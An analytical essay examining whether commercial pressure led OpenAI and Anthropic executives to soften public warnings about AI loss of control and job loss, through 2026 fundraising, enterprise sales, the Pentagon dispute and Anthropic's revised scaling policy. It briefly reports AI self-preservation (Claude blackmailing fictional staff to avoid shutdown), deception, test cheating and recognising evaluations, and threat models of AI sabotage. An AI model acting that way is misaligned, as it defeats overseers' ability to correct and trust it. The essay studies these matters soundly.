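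A smaller deletion fits the commercial explanation better. On the 2022 form, OpenAI described its subsidiaries as bound to follow "uncompromised principles of safety and broad benefit", "unencumbered by profit incentives". The form for 2023 still said that the subsidiaries were legally bound to pursue the mission, but OpenAI dropped both phrases. Altman signed that form six weeks after the October 2024 round, in which the company took money on the understanding that it would lift the cap on profits, so the claim about profit incentives had become hard to defend. The reason for dropping the principles of safety is less clear, although OpenAI rewrote much of that passage in the same year and may only have been shortening it.

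None of these tax forms mentions misalignment or loss of control. "Safely" could refer to a rogue superintelligence or to a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, and most of the lawsuits Ebrahim cites are about the second kind of harm. Removing the word therefore weakened the wording about safety in general. The 2019 announcement, which described machines pursuing the wrong goals, better shows what OpenAI once told investors about losing control of AI.

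## Selling AI to businesses

If talk of losing control of AI puts anyone off, it should be business customers. Investors dealt with OpenAI in a handful of large rounds and could question Altman in private before they paid. Business customers are harder to reassure individually because there are thousands of them. They can also take their work to a rival, and their lawyers and security staff look for problems before anyone signs.

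### Where the revenue comes from

In October 2024 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told Bloomberg that consumer subscriptions brought in about three-quarters of the company's revenue. In mid-2026 the investment firm InterCapital still described OpenAI's revenue as dominated by consumers.

Anthropic, by contrast, sells mostly to businesses. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, put businesses' share of Anthropic's revenue at 80% on 2 June 2026 and counted more than 1,000 customers with contracts above $1 million a year. According to Sacra's analyst profile *Anthropic*, the company's filings for its share sale show that more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to 30 September 2026 and together supplied 74% of revenue. This figure is firmer than PitchBook's but covers only large customers. Few individuals spend that much on a chatbot, so 74% is probably a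 minimum for the business share. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

These customers drove Anthropic's rapid growth. Its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to about $80 billion at the end of October 2026, by Sacra's estimate. In April 2026 Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). In the terms of the worked example, Anthropic's commercial exposure to business customers was by then much higher than OpenAI's. If such customers make executives go quiet about losing control of AI, Amodei should have gone quieter than Altman.

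### What a buyer's staff ask

Analysts who advise corporate buyers write mostly about ordinary business concerns. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* names cost and trust as measures that matter to buyers, and Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* lists reliability, security and the risk of depending on one supplier. Axios quotes Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, calling the risk that businesses would switch to cheaper models "existential".

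The table gives typical questions and the kind of promise that answers each.

| Who asks | Question | What a seller can promise |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Who pays if the system causes a loss? | Compensation up to a fixed limit, often a year's fees |
| Security | Who can read our data, and will you train on it? | Encryption, outside audits, no training on customer data |
| Procurement | What if the price jumps or you retire the model? | A cap on price rises and a period of notice |
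| Operations | How often will it fail? | A guaranteed level of service, with refunds |

A promise of this kind needs an event that both sides can recognise and a sum that the seller can afford. Loss of control meets neither condition. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bank pays $10 million a year for an AI service, and the contract limits the supplier's liability to the same amount. A 2% yearly chance of a breakdown that costs the bank $5 million has an expected cost of $100,000 a year, which the two sides can build into the price. Suppose there is also a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance that the supplier loses control of a system that then does $100 billion of damage, mostly to people other than the bank. The expected cost is $10 million a year, as much as the bank pays, and the liability limit would cover one ten-thousandth of the damage. A written warning might also help someone suing the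 supplier show that the supplier foresaw the harm.

The bank's lawyers have little reason to bring up loss of control either, because the bank would face the same danger if it bought nothing. So its omission from a sales contract is weak evidence that anyone suppressed the subject.

The US military's questions are the best documented of any buyer's, because its dispute with Anthropic went to court. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense) vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret work. Anthropic could tell the department that it cannot see what military users type, and that it cannot alter an installed model or shut it down. It could also say that a model does not change once installed, and that the department and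 its cloud suppliers test each new version themselves.

That last assurance, that the supplier can't switch the AI off, seems odd after the warnings of 2023. People who worry about losing control of AI want somebody to be able to switch it off, and would be uneasy to learn that its maker can't. A military customer has its own off switch and is mostly concerned with which humans have control, so it wants to be sure that the supplier doesn't have one too.

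### Sales language and safety papers

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team and warned that superintelligence could disempower humanity or even drive it extinct. It admitted that it did not yet have a way to stop such a system from going rogue. On 28 August it launched ChatGPT Enterprise, a version of its chatbot for large organisations. The danger that the launch announcement addressed was a data leak. It described encryption, compliance with a security standard called SOC 2, and a promise not to train on customers' data, and it also advertised faster access to GPT-4.

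This messaging is softer because of what it omits and because it shifts to ordinary risks. I would not call it concealment, because both announcements were on OpenAI's website, where any bank's security officer could read them.

In January 2026 Amodei addressed the public and a customer on the same subject, which allows a closer comparison. In a long essay that month he called for "bright red lines" against "AI-enabled totalitarianism", according to the district court's order. On 15 January he emailed Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Department of War, about limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. He wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from its knowledge of how its models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes", and did not second-guess the department's expertise. The email presented the issue as the limits of a product rather than as the political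 danger described in the essay. The author, month and topic were the same, so the audience is the most likely reason for the difference in wording. Amodei still told the customer his objection, but in terms that a procurement official could act on.

Anthropic's description of Claude to the court rewords misalignment in a similar way. Anthropic said its models can produce answers that "diverge from the goals of the people that trained them", and more so when they act without supervision. It said alignment training makes Claude follow human intentions "more reliably". This is accurate and close to the definition of misalignment used here, but a reader could think it describes a software fault.

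The word "trust" is used even more broadly. As an example of how Anthropic sets itself apart on trust, Sacra cites a Super Bowl advertising campaign that promised Claude would stay ad-free.

### Safety as a selling point

Anthropic's executives have long argued that safety helps sell AI. At a WIRED event in December 2025, Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister, compared publishing a model's flaws to a carmaker publishing its crash tests. The comparison fits loss of control less well than it fits flaws in a product customers are about to use, because carmakers don't warn that drivers may be unable to stop future cars.

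Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Dario Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. His company, Anthropic, nevertheless overtook OpenAI among business customers, so a great many of them at least tolerate such talk. This seriously weakens the simplest commercial explanation for executives' softer language, which is that businesses avoid any vendor who talks about catastrophe.

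Ramp's data show what companies bought but not why, so they can't establish whether customers like Anthropic's warnings about AI. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, was among its fastest-growing products, and a firm that wants software written faster may buy it without any view on extinction. Anthropic's reputation also did not protect it when customers preferred other models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links its slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 to unpopular models, a strong rival from OpenAI, and trouble over how long Anthropic keeps customers' data.

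Safety measures can also reduce sales. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix this. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That comes to roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The estimate includes ordinary breaches of contract as well as dangerous uses, so enforcing safety rules would put only some of that revenue at risk.

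### The Pentagon dispute

One customer, the Department of War, did punish Anthropic for a position on safety. It had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

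On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. According to an account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. Suppliers could take this as a clear hint that silence helps sales. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that some uses were beyond what current technology could "safely and reliably do".

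At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave some agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He also said that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation, dated 3 March, was narrower. Anthropic told customers that it covered only work done directly under Department of War contracts.

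Even so, more than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with doubts about continuing to work with it. *Anthropic takes US government to court*, in *The Times of India*, reproduces much of a court declaration by Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief. *Anthropic Claims Pentagon Feud Could Cost It Billions* summarises Rao's estimates of the damage under two readings of the government's orders, along with other executives' accounts of particular deals.

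| Reported effect, March 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Forecast of annual recurring revenue from the public sector | Cut by about $150 million, from over $500 million |
| Two financial firms that would not sign without a right to cancel | $80 million together |
| A deal put on hold | $15 million |
| A customer that halved its order | $5 million |
| Rao's estimate if customers dropped Claude only from military work | Hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 |
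| Rao's estimate if many customers read the orders broadly | Several billion dollars in 2026 |

The first four rows add up to $250 million. ArcaMax reported that at a hearing in March, Anthropic's lawyer also mentioned a financial company that had paused talks on a $50 million contract. This may be one of the two firms in the table. If it isn't, the total is $300 million, which is still under 1% of the $33.2 billion in revenue that Anthropic recorded in the first nine months of 2026. Its revenue rose by about 144% from the first quarter to the second, immediately after the ban.

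The dispute may still have harmed Anthropic despite these figures. Anthropic described its losses to a judge it wanted to convince, but the judge suspended the measures on 26 March, so the cost of a full ban is unknown. Sales might also have grown faster without the dispute. Some large companies supported Anthropic, including Microsoft (2026), which filed a brief backing its request for an emergency order. The public seems to have approved as well. Claude reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps on 28 February, ahead of ChatGPT, according to an article by Barbara Booth on LightSource.

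Anthropic brought two cases because the department had relied on two laws, and the courts ruled differently. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. She noted that Anthropic could not tamper with an installed model, and that Michael had emailed Amodei "we are very close here" the day after the formal designation. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Claude's exclusion under the other law. The majority found that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse military tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon could therefore keep removing Claude from its systems. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and warned in its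 prospectus that the dispute might lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protections.

The rulings suggest different answers about what the government was punishing. The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused silently. Judge Lin disagreed. Anthropic had held the same position for months in polite private talks, and she found no mention of a supply-chain risk until the argument became public. The penalties came a day after Amodei's statement, and in his memorandum justifying them, Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". If she is right, the government punished Anthropic more for speaking in public than for refusing in private, and that is the penalty that makes executives go quiet in the two-audience model. The appeals court put more weight on what Anthropic might do to its product.

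Amodei softened his tone on one point. After the ban, he wrote to staff that much of what OpenAI and the department were saying was "just straight up lies". When the message leaked, he apologised for its tone and said that it did not reflect his considered views. Rarely can an executive's private words, public words and commercial trouble all be dated to within about a week. But he was backing away from insults to a customer and a rival, and Anthropic kept both restrictions and sued.

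Neither side's argument in the dispute depended on Claude escaping human control. Anthropic objected to what people might order Claude to do, and on autonomous weapons it argued that the model would make mistakes. When Michael warned of "a black box controlled by a hostile party", he meant control by Anthropic.

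## Anthropic's private fundraising, 2021 to May 2026

Anthropic closed a $30 billion funding round in February 2026, the same month its chief executive, Amodei, defied the Pentagon. The company needed investors more than any single customer, because building its models cost far more than its early sales brought in. It raised money faster than almost any company before it while Amodei kept warning about AI. This makes Anthropic the hardest case for the view that commercial pressure led AI executives to soften their talk of losing control of AI.

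### The rounds and the warnings

Anthropic had little reason to play down the risks of AI to its first investors. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who funds research on existential risk, led the 2021 round. Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a donor to similar causes, led the next. From 2023 the money came increasingly from technology companies, large funds and, later, government investment funds.

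The table lists the main investments alongside Amodei's main public statements. The figures from March 2025 onwards come from Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic raises $65B in Series H funding*. The earlier figures come from the companies' announcements, which did not include valuations.

| Date | Money raised | Valuation | Amodei's statement | Place of misalignment in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
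| May 2021 | $124 million | | | |
| April 2022 | $580 million | | | |
| May 2023 | $450 million | | Signs the extinction statement | Not specified |
| July 2023 | | | Senate testimony | A longer-term danger, behind biological weapons |
| September 2023 | Up to $4 billion from Amazon | | | |
| October 2024 | | | "Machines of Loving Grace" | In passing |
| November 2024 | $4 billion more from Amazon | | | |
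| March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | | |
| April 2025 | | | "The Urgency of Interpretability" | A main reason for studying how models work inside |
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | | |
| January 2026 | | | "The Adolescence of Technology" | First of five risks, and the longest section |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | | |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | | |

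The last four rounds add up to $111.5 billion in about 15 months, during which Anthropic's valuation rose almost sixteenfold. The May round included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already promised (Anthropic, 2026), so the new money in it was closer to $50 billion. The round made Anthropic the most valuable AI start-up in the world (Nolan, 2026). Within days, the company had filed confidentially for an IPO, according to *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* (Dina, 2026).

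Amodei became more outspoken over this period. In August 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he was happy for people to think of him as "boring and low profile" (quoted in Where's Your Ed At's *The Hater's Guide to Anthropic*). In 2025 he told Big Technology, a newsletter, that as AI grew more powerful he had wanted to speak "more forcefully, more publicly". He was talking mostly about how fast AI was improving, so the remark is only indirect evidence about warnings. Still, if investors had frightened him into silence, he would have become less outspoken.

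### What Anthropic told investors in 2023

While raising its 2023 round, Anthropic showed investors a presentation that TechCrunch obtained and described that April. The company planned to build a model called Claude-Next, ten times as capable as the strongest AI then available, and expected to spend $1 billion on it over 18 months. It wrote that such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and predicted that companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

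The passages TechCrunch published stress scale, cost and a lasting lead, and don't mention any danger to humanity. Amodei signed the extinction statement the next month. He appears to have given investors and the public different messages, although investors could also read the statement, and Anthropic never told them that the technology was safe.

The talk of a lasting lead was also in tension with Anthropic's public position that it did not want to speed up the race to build more capable AI. Reading "anyone" as only newcomers is strained in a document meant to raise this much money, though it would reconcile the two, since Anthropic could then stay level with OpenAI and still leave the rest behind.

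Anthropic's pitch to investors and its warning about misalignment both rest on the belief that AI will soon be powerful enough to transform the economy. Investors can conclude from this that the winners will be enormously rich, while people worried about misalignment can conclude that mistakes may become impossible to undo. Anthropic didn't have to hide its view of AI's power from either group, because it could choose which consequence to draw.

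### Two essays

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei described what AI might do for health, poverty, peace and work "if everything goes right". He published it less than three weeks after Altman's "The Intelligence Age" and about six weeks before Amazon promised another $4 billion. Judged by timing alone, it looks as suspicious as Altman's essay. Amodei mentions misalignment only in passing, remarking that with an unaligned AI "we're back to talking about risks".

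Unlike Altman, he told readers what he was leaving out and why. He wrote that market forces would deliver most of AI's benefits anyway, but people could still change the risks. He also thought AI companies sounded like propagandists when they praised AI, and that too much "talking your book" was bad for the soul. He therefore predicted that Anthropic would probably keep talking mostly about risks, and 15 months later he published a much longer essay about the dangers.

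In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asks the reader to imagine that 50 million people appear in one country in about 2027, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and thinking ten times as fast as everyone else. A national security adviser would first want to know whether the country was hostile. Amodei calls this category of risk "autonomy risks", which covers both misalignment and loss of control.

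Amodei rejects two positions. The first is that AI can't turn on people because its makers train it to obey. He cites cases of deception, blackmail and cheating in tests, some of them by his company's model, Claude. In one experiment, Claude was told that it was about to be shut down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. The second position is that training will inevitably produce AI that seeks power, since power helps with almost any goal. Amodei thinks this argument is neat but doesn't prove its conclusion, because it assumes that an AI single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, while real models pick up a jumble of humanlike personalities from the text they learn from.

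He worries instead that models behave strangely for many reasons, that some of this behaviour will be persistent and destructive, and that a very capable model could do enormous damage with it. Testing may not catch the problem, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise some of Anthropic's tests as tests. He concludes that misalignment is "a real risk with a measurable probability of happening", but denies that it is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles".

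That last phrase is milder than the language of people who expect catastrophe, but not obviously milder than Amodei's own earlier language. In a 2023 interview, he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation at 10% to 25%, which covered misuse and conflict as well as misalignment. His odds for misalignment alone can't have been higher, so they too fell well short of "probable". In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic who watches for backsliding, found the essay "entirely consistent" with Amodei's previous statements. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought the remedies more interesting than the warnings, which Amodei had been giving for years.

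Section lengths in an audio version from LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026) roughly measure the essay's emphasis. Autonomy risks take almost 26 of the 114 minutes, economic disruption takes 23, misuse for destruction and misuse for seizing power take 19 each, and indirect effects take four. Loss of control came first and got the most space, but about three-quarters of the essay covered other subjects.

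People who only read about the essay in the press may have missed that part. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) put mass job losses first in its list of warnings. Quartz summarised the dangers as bioterror, autocracy, labour upheaval and concentrated wealth, and did not mention AI acting on its own. It also remarked that Amodei was speaking from "a podium built out of venture capital". Because reporters choose what to pass on, an executive can discuss loss of control at length and still frighten few customers.

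The timing still counts somewhat against the commercial explanation. The essay appeared on 26 January 2026, shortly before Anthropic closed its $30 billion round. The previous month, Fortune (2025) had relayed a report that Anthropic had hired a law firm to explore a stock market listing. Amodei was therefore publicly describing his product's misbehaviour while raising money from private investors and reportedly considering a listing. He also wrote that the danger was "considerably closer" in 2026 than in 2023, at a time when he thought policymakers had lost interest in it.

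A critic might answer that a warning followed by a remedy is good publicity. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, analysed 14 texts by leading AI executives and found that they commonly acknowledged risks as a preamble to proposing more technology. Part of Amodei's essay fits this pattern, because he recommends better training methods and tools for looking inside models, both of which Anthropic develops. But he also asks for legislation, arguing that commercial competition will make it "increasingly hard" for companies to attend to autonomy risks and that only laws can fix this.

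There is one account of what Amodei told investors in private, from Weinberg, Palazzolo and Efrati, reporters at The Information. They describe a meeting with investors and advisers in early 2026 at which a director suggested a charm offensive about AI's benefits, such as new drugs. Amodei refused and said, "The stakes here are more existential," according to a person who was there. The account rests on that one anonymous source, and "existential" need not mean loss of control. But under the two-audience model, an executive facing commercial pressure tells investors something more soothing than he believes, and Amodei reportedly rejected a suggestion to do so.

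### The Gulf memo

Amodei's actions changed more than his language. In 2024 Anthropic turned down Saudi investment on national security grounds. In July 2025 he told staff, in a message WIRED obtained, that the company would seek money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar.

Amodei admitted that Gulf investment would "enrich dictators", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. He wrote that refusing to let any bad person benefit from Anthropic's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". TechRepublic's *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* reports that he thought the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest. He also thought Anthropic would find it substantially harder to stay among the leading developers without that money.

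Other AI companies were already making deals in the Gulf, and Amodei wrote that, "having failed to prevent that dynamic at the collective level", Anthropic was stuck with it, The American Bazaar reported. He offered some limits, including that Anthropic would not build data centres there.

Anthropic listed MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, among the significant investors in its May 2026 round, and Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reported that Qatar's state fund had invested again. That same month, Anthropic published a policy paper on staying ahead of authoritarian governments. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, pointed out that the paper focused on China and did not mention Abu Dhabi's stake in Anthropic.

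The memo is unusually good evidence because an executive explained to colleagues, without expecting outsiders to read it, how he weighed a principle against capital and chose the capital. But the principle was about who profits from AI and who gains power through it. Nothing in the published passages suggests that Gulf investors wanted Amodei to say less about misalignment. His company also kept warning about authoritarian AI after taking the money, even if it was selective about which governments it named.

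### The promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic changed a promise that bore much more directly on loss of control. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules first published in September 2023, had required the company to have matching safeguards ready if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability. If it failed to keep up, Anthropic was to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original wording quoted by PC Gamer. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research group GovAI, also describe the old policy as a commitment to pause.

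Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) makes the company's duty to pause depend on what other companies do, which was not normally the case under the old policy.

| Situation when Anthropic cannot show that a highly capable model is safe | Policy of 2023 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No rival is close | Pause | Delay for as long as Anthropic has a significant lead |
| Every close rival has strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until Anthropic's safeguards are at least as good |
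| A close rival is careless | Pause | No commitment to delay |

Suppose Anthropic and a competitor are each a few months from a model that can do AI research without people, and Anthropic can't rule out that its model has dangerous goals. If the competitor has solved this problem, Anthropic must wait until it has too. If the competitor has ignored the problem, Anthropic may carry on, so its promise to wait no longer covers the case that is more frightening to anyone afraid of losing control of AI.

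Anthropic argues that a lone pause would do little good in that case, because the danger to the world depends on all developers together. It says that if the careful ones stopped, they would lose their ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, and "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. Anthropic (2026) also explained the change by saying that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the US government had turned against regulation, and that a single company might find the highest safeguards impossible to build. It cited a study in which RAND judged the strictest level of security "currently not possible".

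Anthropic was blunter about competition when speaking to journalists. Semafor reports that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement to Business Insider, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would now release models based on arguments that it found reasonable itself. The new policy does require published risk reports every three to six months, some with outside reviewers. The old promise was also vaguer than it sounded, because Anthropic had never fully defined the safeguards for its higher danger levels. Still, having to publish a report explaining why it didn't stop puts a different kind of pressure on a company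 than having to stop. The competitor clauses were still in the contents of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect that July.

Anthropic weakened its promise about misalignment in Version 3.0 of the policy, but the document still describes the danger at length. It describes AI systems that might sabotage the company developing them, tamper with the training of their successors, and manipulate the evidence people use to judge their safety. This is more specific than anything in the extinction statement.

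### Three ways to read the record

In Farrell and Gibbons' terms, the essays were cheap talk and the promise to pause was not, which may be why Anthropic backed away only from the promise. Keeping such a promise directly costs the company money, and more as the business grows. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $1 billion at the start of 2025, according to Anthropic (2025), and had passed $47 billion by May 2026. Anthropic would therefore lose much more by falling a generation behind its rivals than it would have in 2023, while the cost of describing the danger has barely changed.

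On this account, money changed Anthropic's commitments but not how it talks about losing control of AI. The Gulf memo and the scaling policy both support this, and in both Anthropic gives nearly the same reason, that one company can't hold back when everyone else has failed to. The account is weakest in attributing the change to money. Anthropic's stated reasons for the policy change concern rivals, regulation and technical difficulty, and nobody has reported that an investor asked for it. Competition for customers and capital is commercial pressure, but Anthropic might also want to stay ahead because it believes careful developers should lead.

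A simpler reading is that money had no effect on what Amodei said about losing control. The record from 2023 to May 2026 fits this well. He gave his fullest warning when he had the most to lose, and he made a similar point to investors privately. But nobody can observe what he would have said without investors, and he might have stated the odds more prominently.

The remaining possibility is that investors backed Anthropic partly because of its warnings. The warnings were presumably the main attraction for Tallinn, who gave money to prevent AI catastrophes. The evidence that they attracted later investors is thin. The lead investors whom Anthropic quoted in May 2026 talked about adoption by large companies, technical progress and "the enormous opportunity ahead". One praised the company's mission and culture, and none mentioned danger. When the Pentagon dispute broke out, Fortune (2026) found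 Anthropic's investors divided over Amodei's stand. It also relayed a report that Andy Jassy, who heads Amazon, one of the largest investors, had declined to take Anthropic's side when he met Hegseth.

Revenue also explains much of Anthropic's valuation. Investors valued the company at roughly 37 times its annualised revenue in September 2025 and roughly 21 times in May 2026. The multiple fell as Amodei's warnings grew longer, which suggests that the warnings were not adding much to the price, although slower expected growth could have hidden a small premium from them. Anthropic also sells safety in a less alarming form. On the day of the May round, it released a model that it described as less likely to deceive users, a claim about misalignment that customers can welcome.

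Investors' internal papers could show which of these readings is right. Before a fund invests a billion dollars, its staff write a memorandum on why the investment is good and what could go wrong. If those memoranda list Amodei's warnings as an asset, the warnings helped attract investment. If they list them as a problem to manage, he was warning even though it made raising money harder. If they barely mention them, investors probably regarded the essays as harmless, which would explain why nobody had to silence him. Board papers from the winter of 2025–26 would show whether the promise to pause came up in negotiations over the $30 billion round, and whether finance staff or safety researchers first objected to it.

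Even without leaked papers, Anthropic's conduct could offer evidence of whether the argument about careless rivals is sincere. Its new policy commits it to delay a dangerous model when it is clearly ahead. The argument would look sincere if Anthropic had such a lead, could not show that its model was safe, and delayed it despite complaints from customers and shareholders. Competition would look more like an excuse if the company found a reason to release the model anyway.

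## The retreat from job-loss warnings in spring 2026

In May 2026, as Anthropic and OpenAI prepared to go public, Amodei and Altman both began to sound calmer about unemployment. This is the best-documented case of AI executives softening a warning close to an IPO, but the warning was about jobs, not losing control of AI.

### The claims of 2025

Amodei made his best-known forecast in an interview that Axios published on 28 May 2025. He said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He told AI companies and the government to stop "sugar-coating" this, and suggested a tax on his own industry to help pay for the damage. Later summaries often broadened the forecast. *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs apocalypse prophecies* (Rogelberg, 2026) left out "entry-level", which extended the claim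 from junior staff to all office workers.

Altman's statements the following month were milder and less exact. In "The Gentle Singularity" he expected "whole classes of jobs going away", but thought the world would grow rich quickly enough to consider entirely new policies, according to Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*. He told his brother Jack's podcast that a lot of jobs would go, but that people had always been good at finding new things to do. At a live recording of the podcast *Hard Fork* in late June, he was asked if he believed Amodei's forecast and said, "No, I don't," according to Barchart. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said the company had no evidence of businesses replacing entry-level workers wholesale. One of the hosts explained in Platformer's *Sam Altman upstages the critics* that Altman and Lightcap thought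 technology takes longer to spread through society than Amodei was suggesting.

Altman therefore had much less to take back than Amodei did.

### Two audiences of bankers

On 5 May 2026, Amodei became the first to soften his job-loss warnings, on stage in New York with Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase. The event was partly a product launch, at which Anthropic announced a set of AI agents for financial firms (Fortune, 2026). One of the company's slides read "Coding has changed forever. Finance is next", according to The Star's *Anthropic deepens finance push as CEO Amodei warns of software disruption* (2026).

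There Amodei argued that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will spend all their time on the other 10% and become about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reports that Amodei invoked the Jevons paradox, named after a Victorian economist who noticed that efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal by making coal cheaper to use. If AI makes legal work cheap, people may buy so much more of it that lawyers stay busy.

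Amodei had conceded little, as simple arithmetic shows. If each worker produces ten times as much, a profession of 100 people still needs all 100 only if customers want ten times as much work. If they want twice as much, it needs 20. The same prediction about technology is therefore consistent with either full employment or the mass unemployment he described in 2025, depending on how fast demand grows. Amodei raised this difficulty himself almost at the same time, saying that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might cause a "big disruption".

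Amodei had already made a very similar argument the previous autumn to Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, at its Dreamforce conference (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* describes the conversation). He then repeated his job-loss warning on *60 Minutes* in November and in "The Adolescence of Technology" in January. He seems to have held both views at once, stressing the multiplier to businesses and the job losses to everyone else. This is better evidence that his emphasis depended on his audience than that he changed his mind in May.

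Altman spoke by video on 26 May to a Sydney conference run by Commonwealth Bank of Australia, an OpenAI customer. He told Matt Comyn, the bank's chief executive, that OpenAI had been "roughly right" about technology but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong". According to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026), he cited no employment figures. He described letting an AI answer his messages and concluding that people care about dealing with people.

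He also kept some of the warning, defending his decision to raise the risk of job losses and saying "it still may" happen. Commonwealth Bank's *‘We try to think out loud’* (2026) adds that he called it "psychologically convenient" to pretend that the changes were all far off.

His confession is a little puzzling, because he had publicly rejected Amodei's forecast eleven months earlier. Perhaps he had been more worried in 2025 than he let on, or perhaps he exaggerated his old fears in 2026 to make the good news sound better. He also told Comyn that he did not expect the kind of jobs apocalypse "some of the companies in our space advocate or talk about". This remark was presumably aimed at Anthropic, and it suggests a more ordinary commercial motive, to look more reassuring than a rival in front of a customer.

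### The filing dates

Anthropic disclosed on 1 June that it had filed confidentially for an IPO, and OpenAI did the same on 8 June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). On the day Altman spoke, Reuters still described OpenAI as preparing to file in the coming weeks.

| Date | Event | Main listeners | Message on jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2025 | Amodei's interview | Officials and the public | AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs |
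| June 2025 | Altman's essay and podcasts | The public | Many jobs will go, but more slowly than Amodei expects |
| January 2026 | Amodei's essay | Policymakers and the public | AI could substitute for human labour in general |
| March 2026 | Altman's remarks | The public | The next few years will be a "painful adjustment" |
| 5 May 2026 | Amodei's appearance with Dimon | Banks and other financial firms | Automation can multiply what workers do |
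| 26 May 2026 | Altman's interview with Comyn | A corporate customer | No jobs apocalypse |
| 1 June 2026 | Anthropic discloses its filing | Prospective shareholders | |
| 8 June 2026 | OpenAI discloses its filing | Prospective shareholders | |
| By 11 June 2026 | Amodei's policy essay | Policymakers and the public | Lasting job loss may be unavoidable |

Amodei spoke 27 days before his company's disclosure and Altman 13 days before his. Both companies had been moving towards an IPO for months, and Altman had called a listing the "most likely path" for OpenAI the previous autumn. Anything either man said between then and June therefore came shortly before an IPO, including Amodei's January essay and Altman's prediction of a "painful adjustment", which Fortune (2026) reported on 12 March. A critic who considers only the May remarks will see a closer match with the IPO timetable than the full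 record supports.

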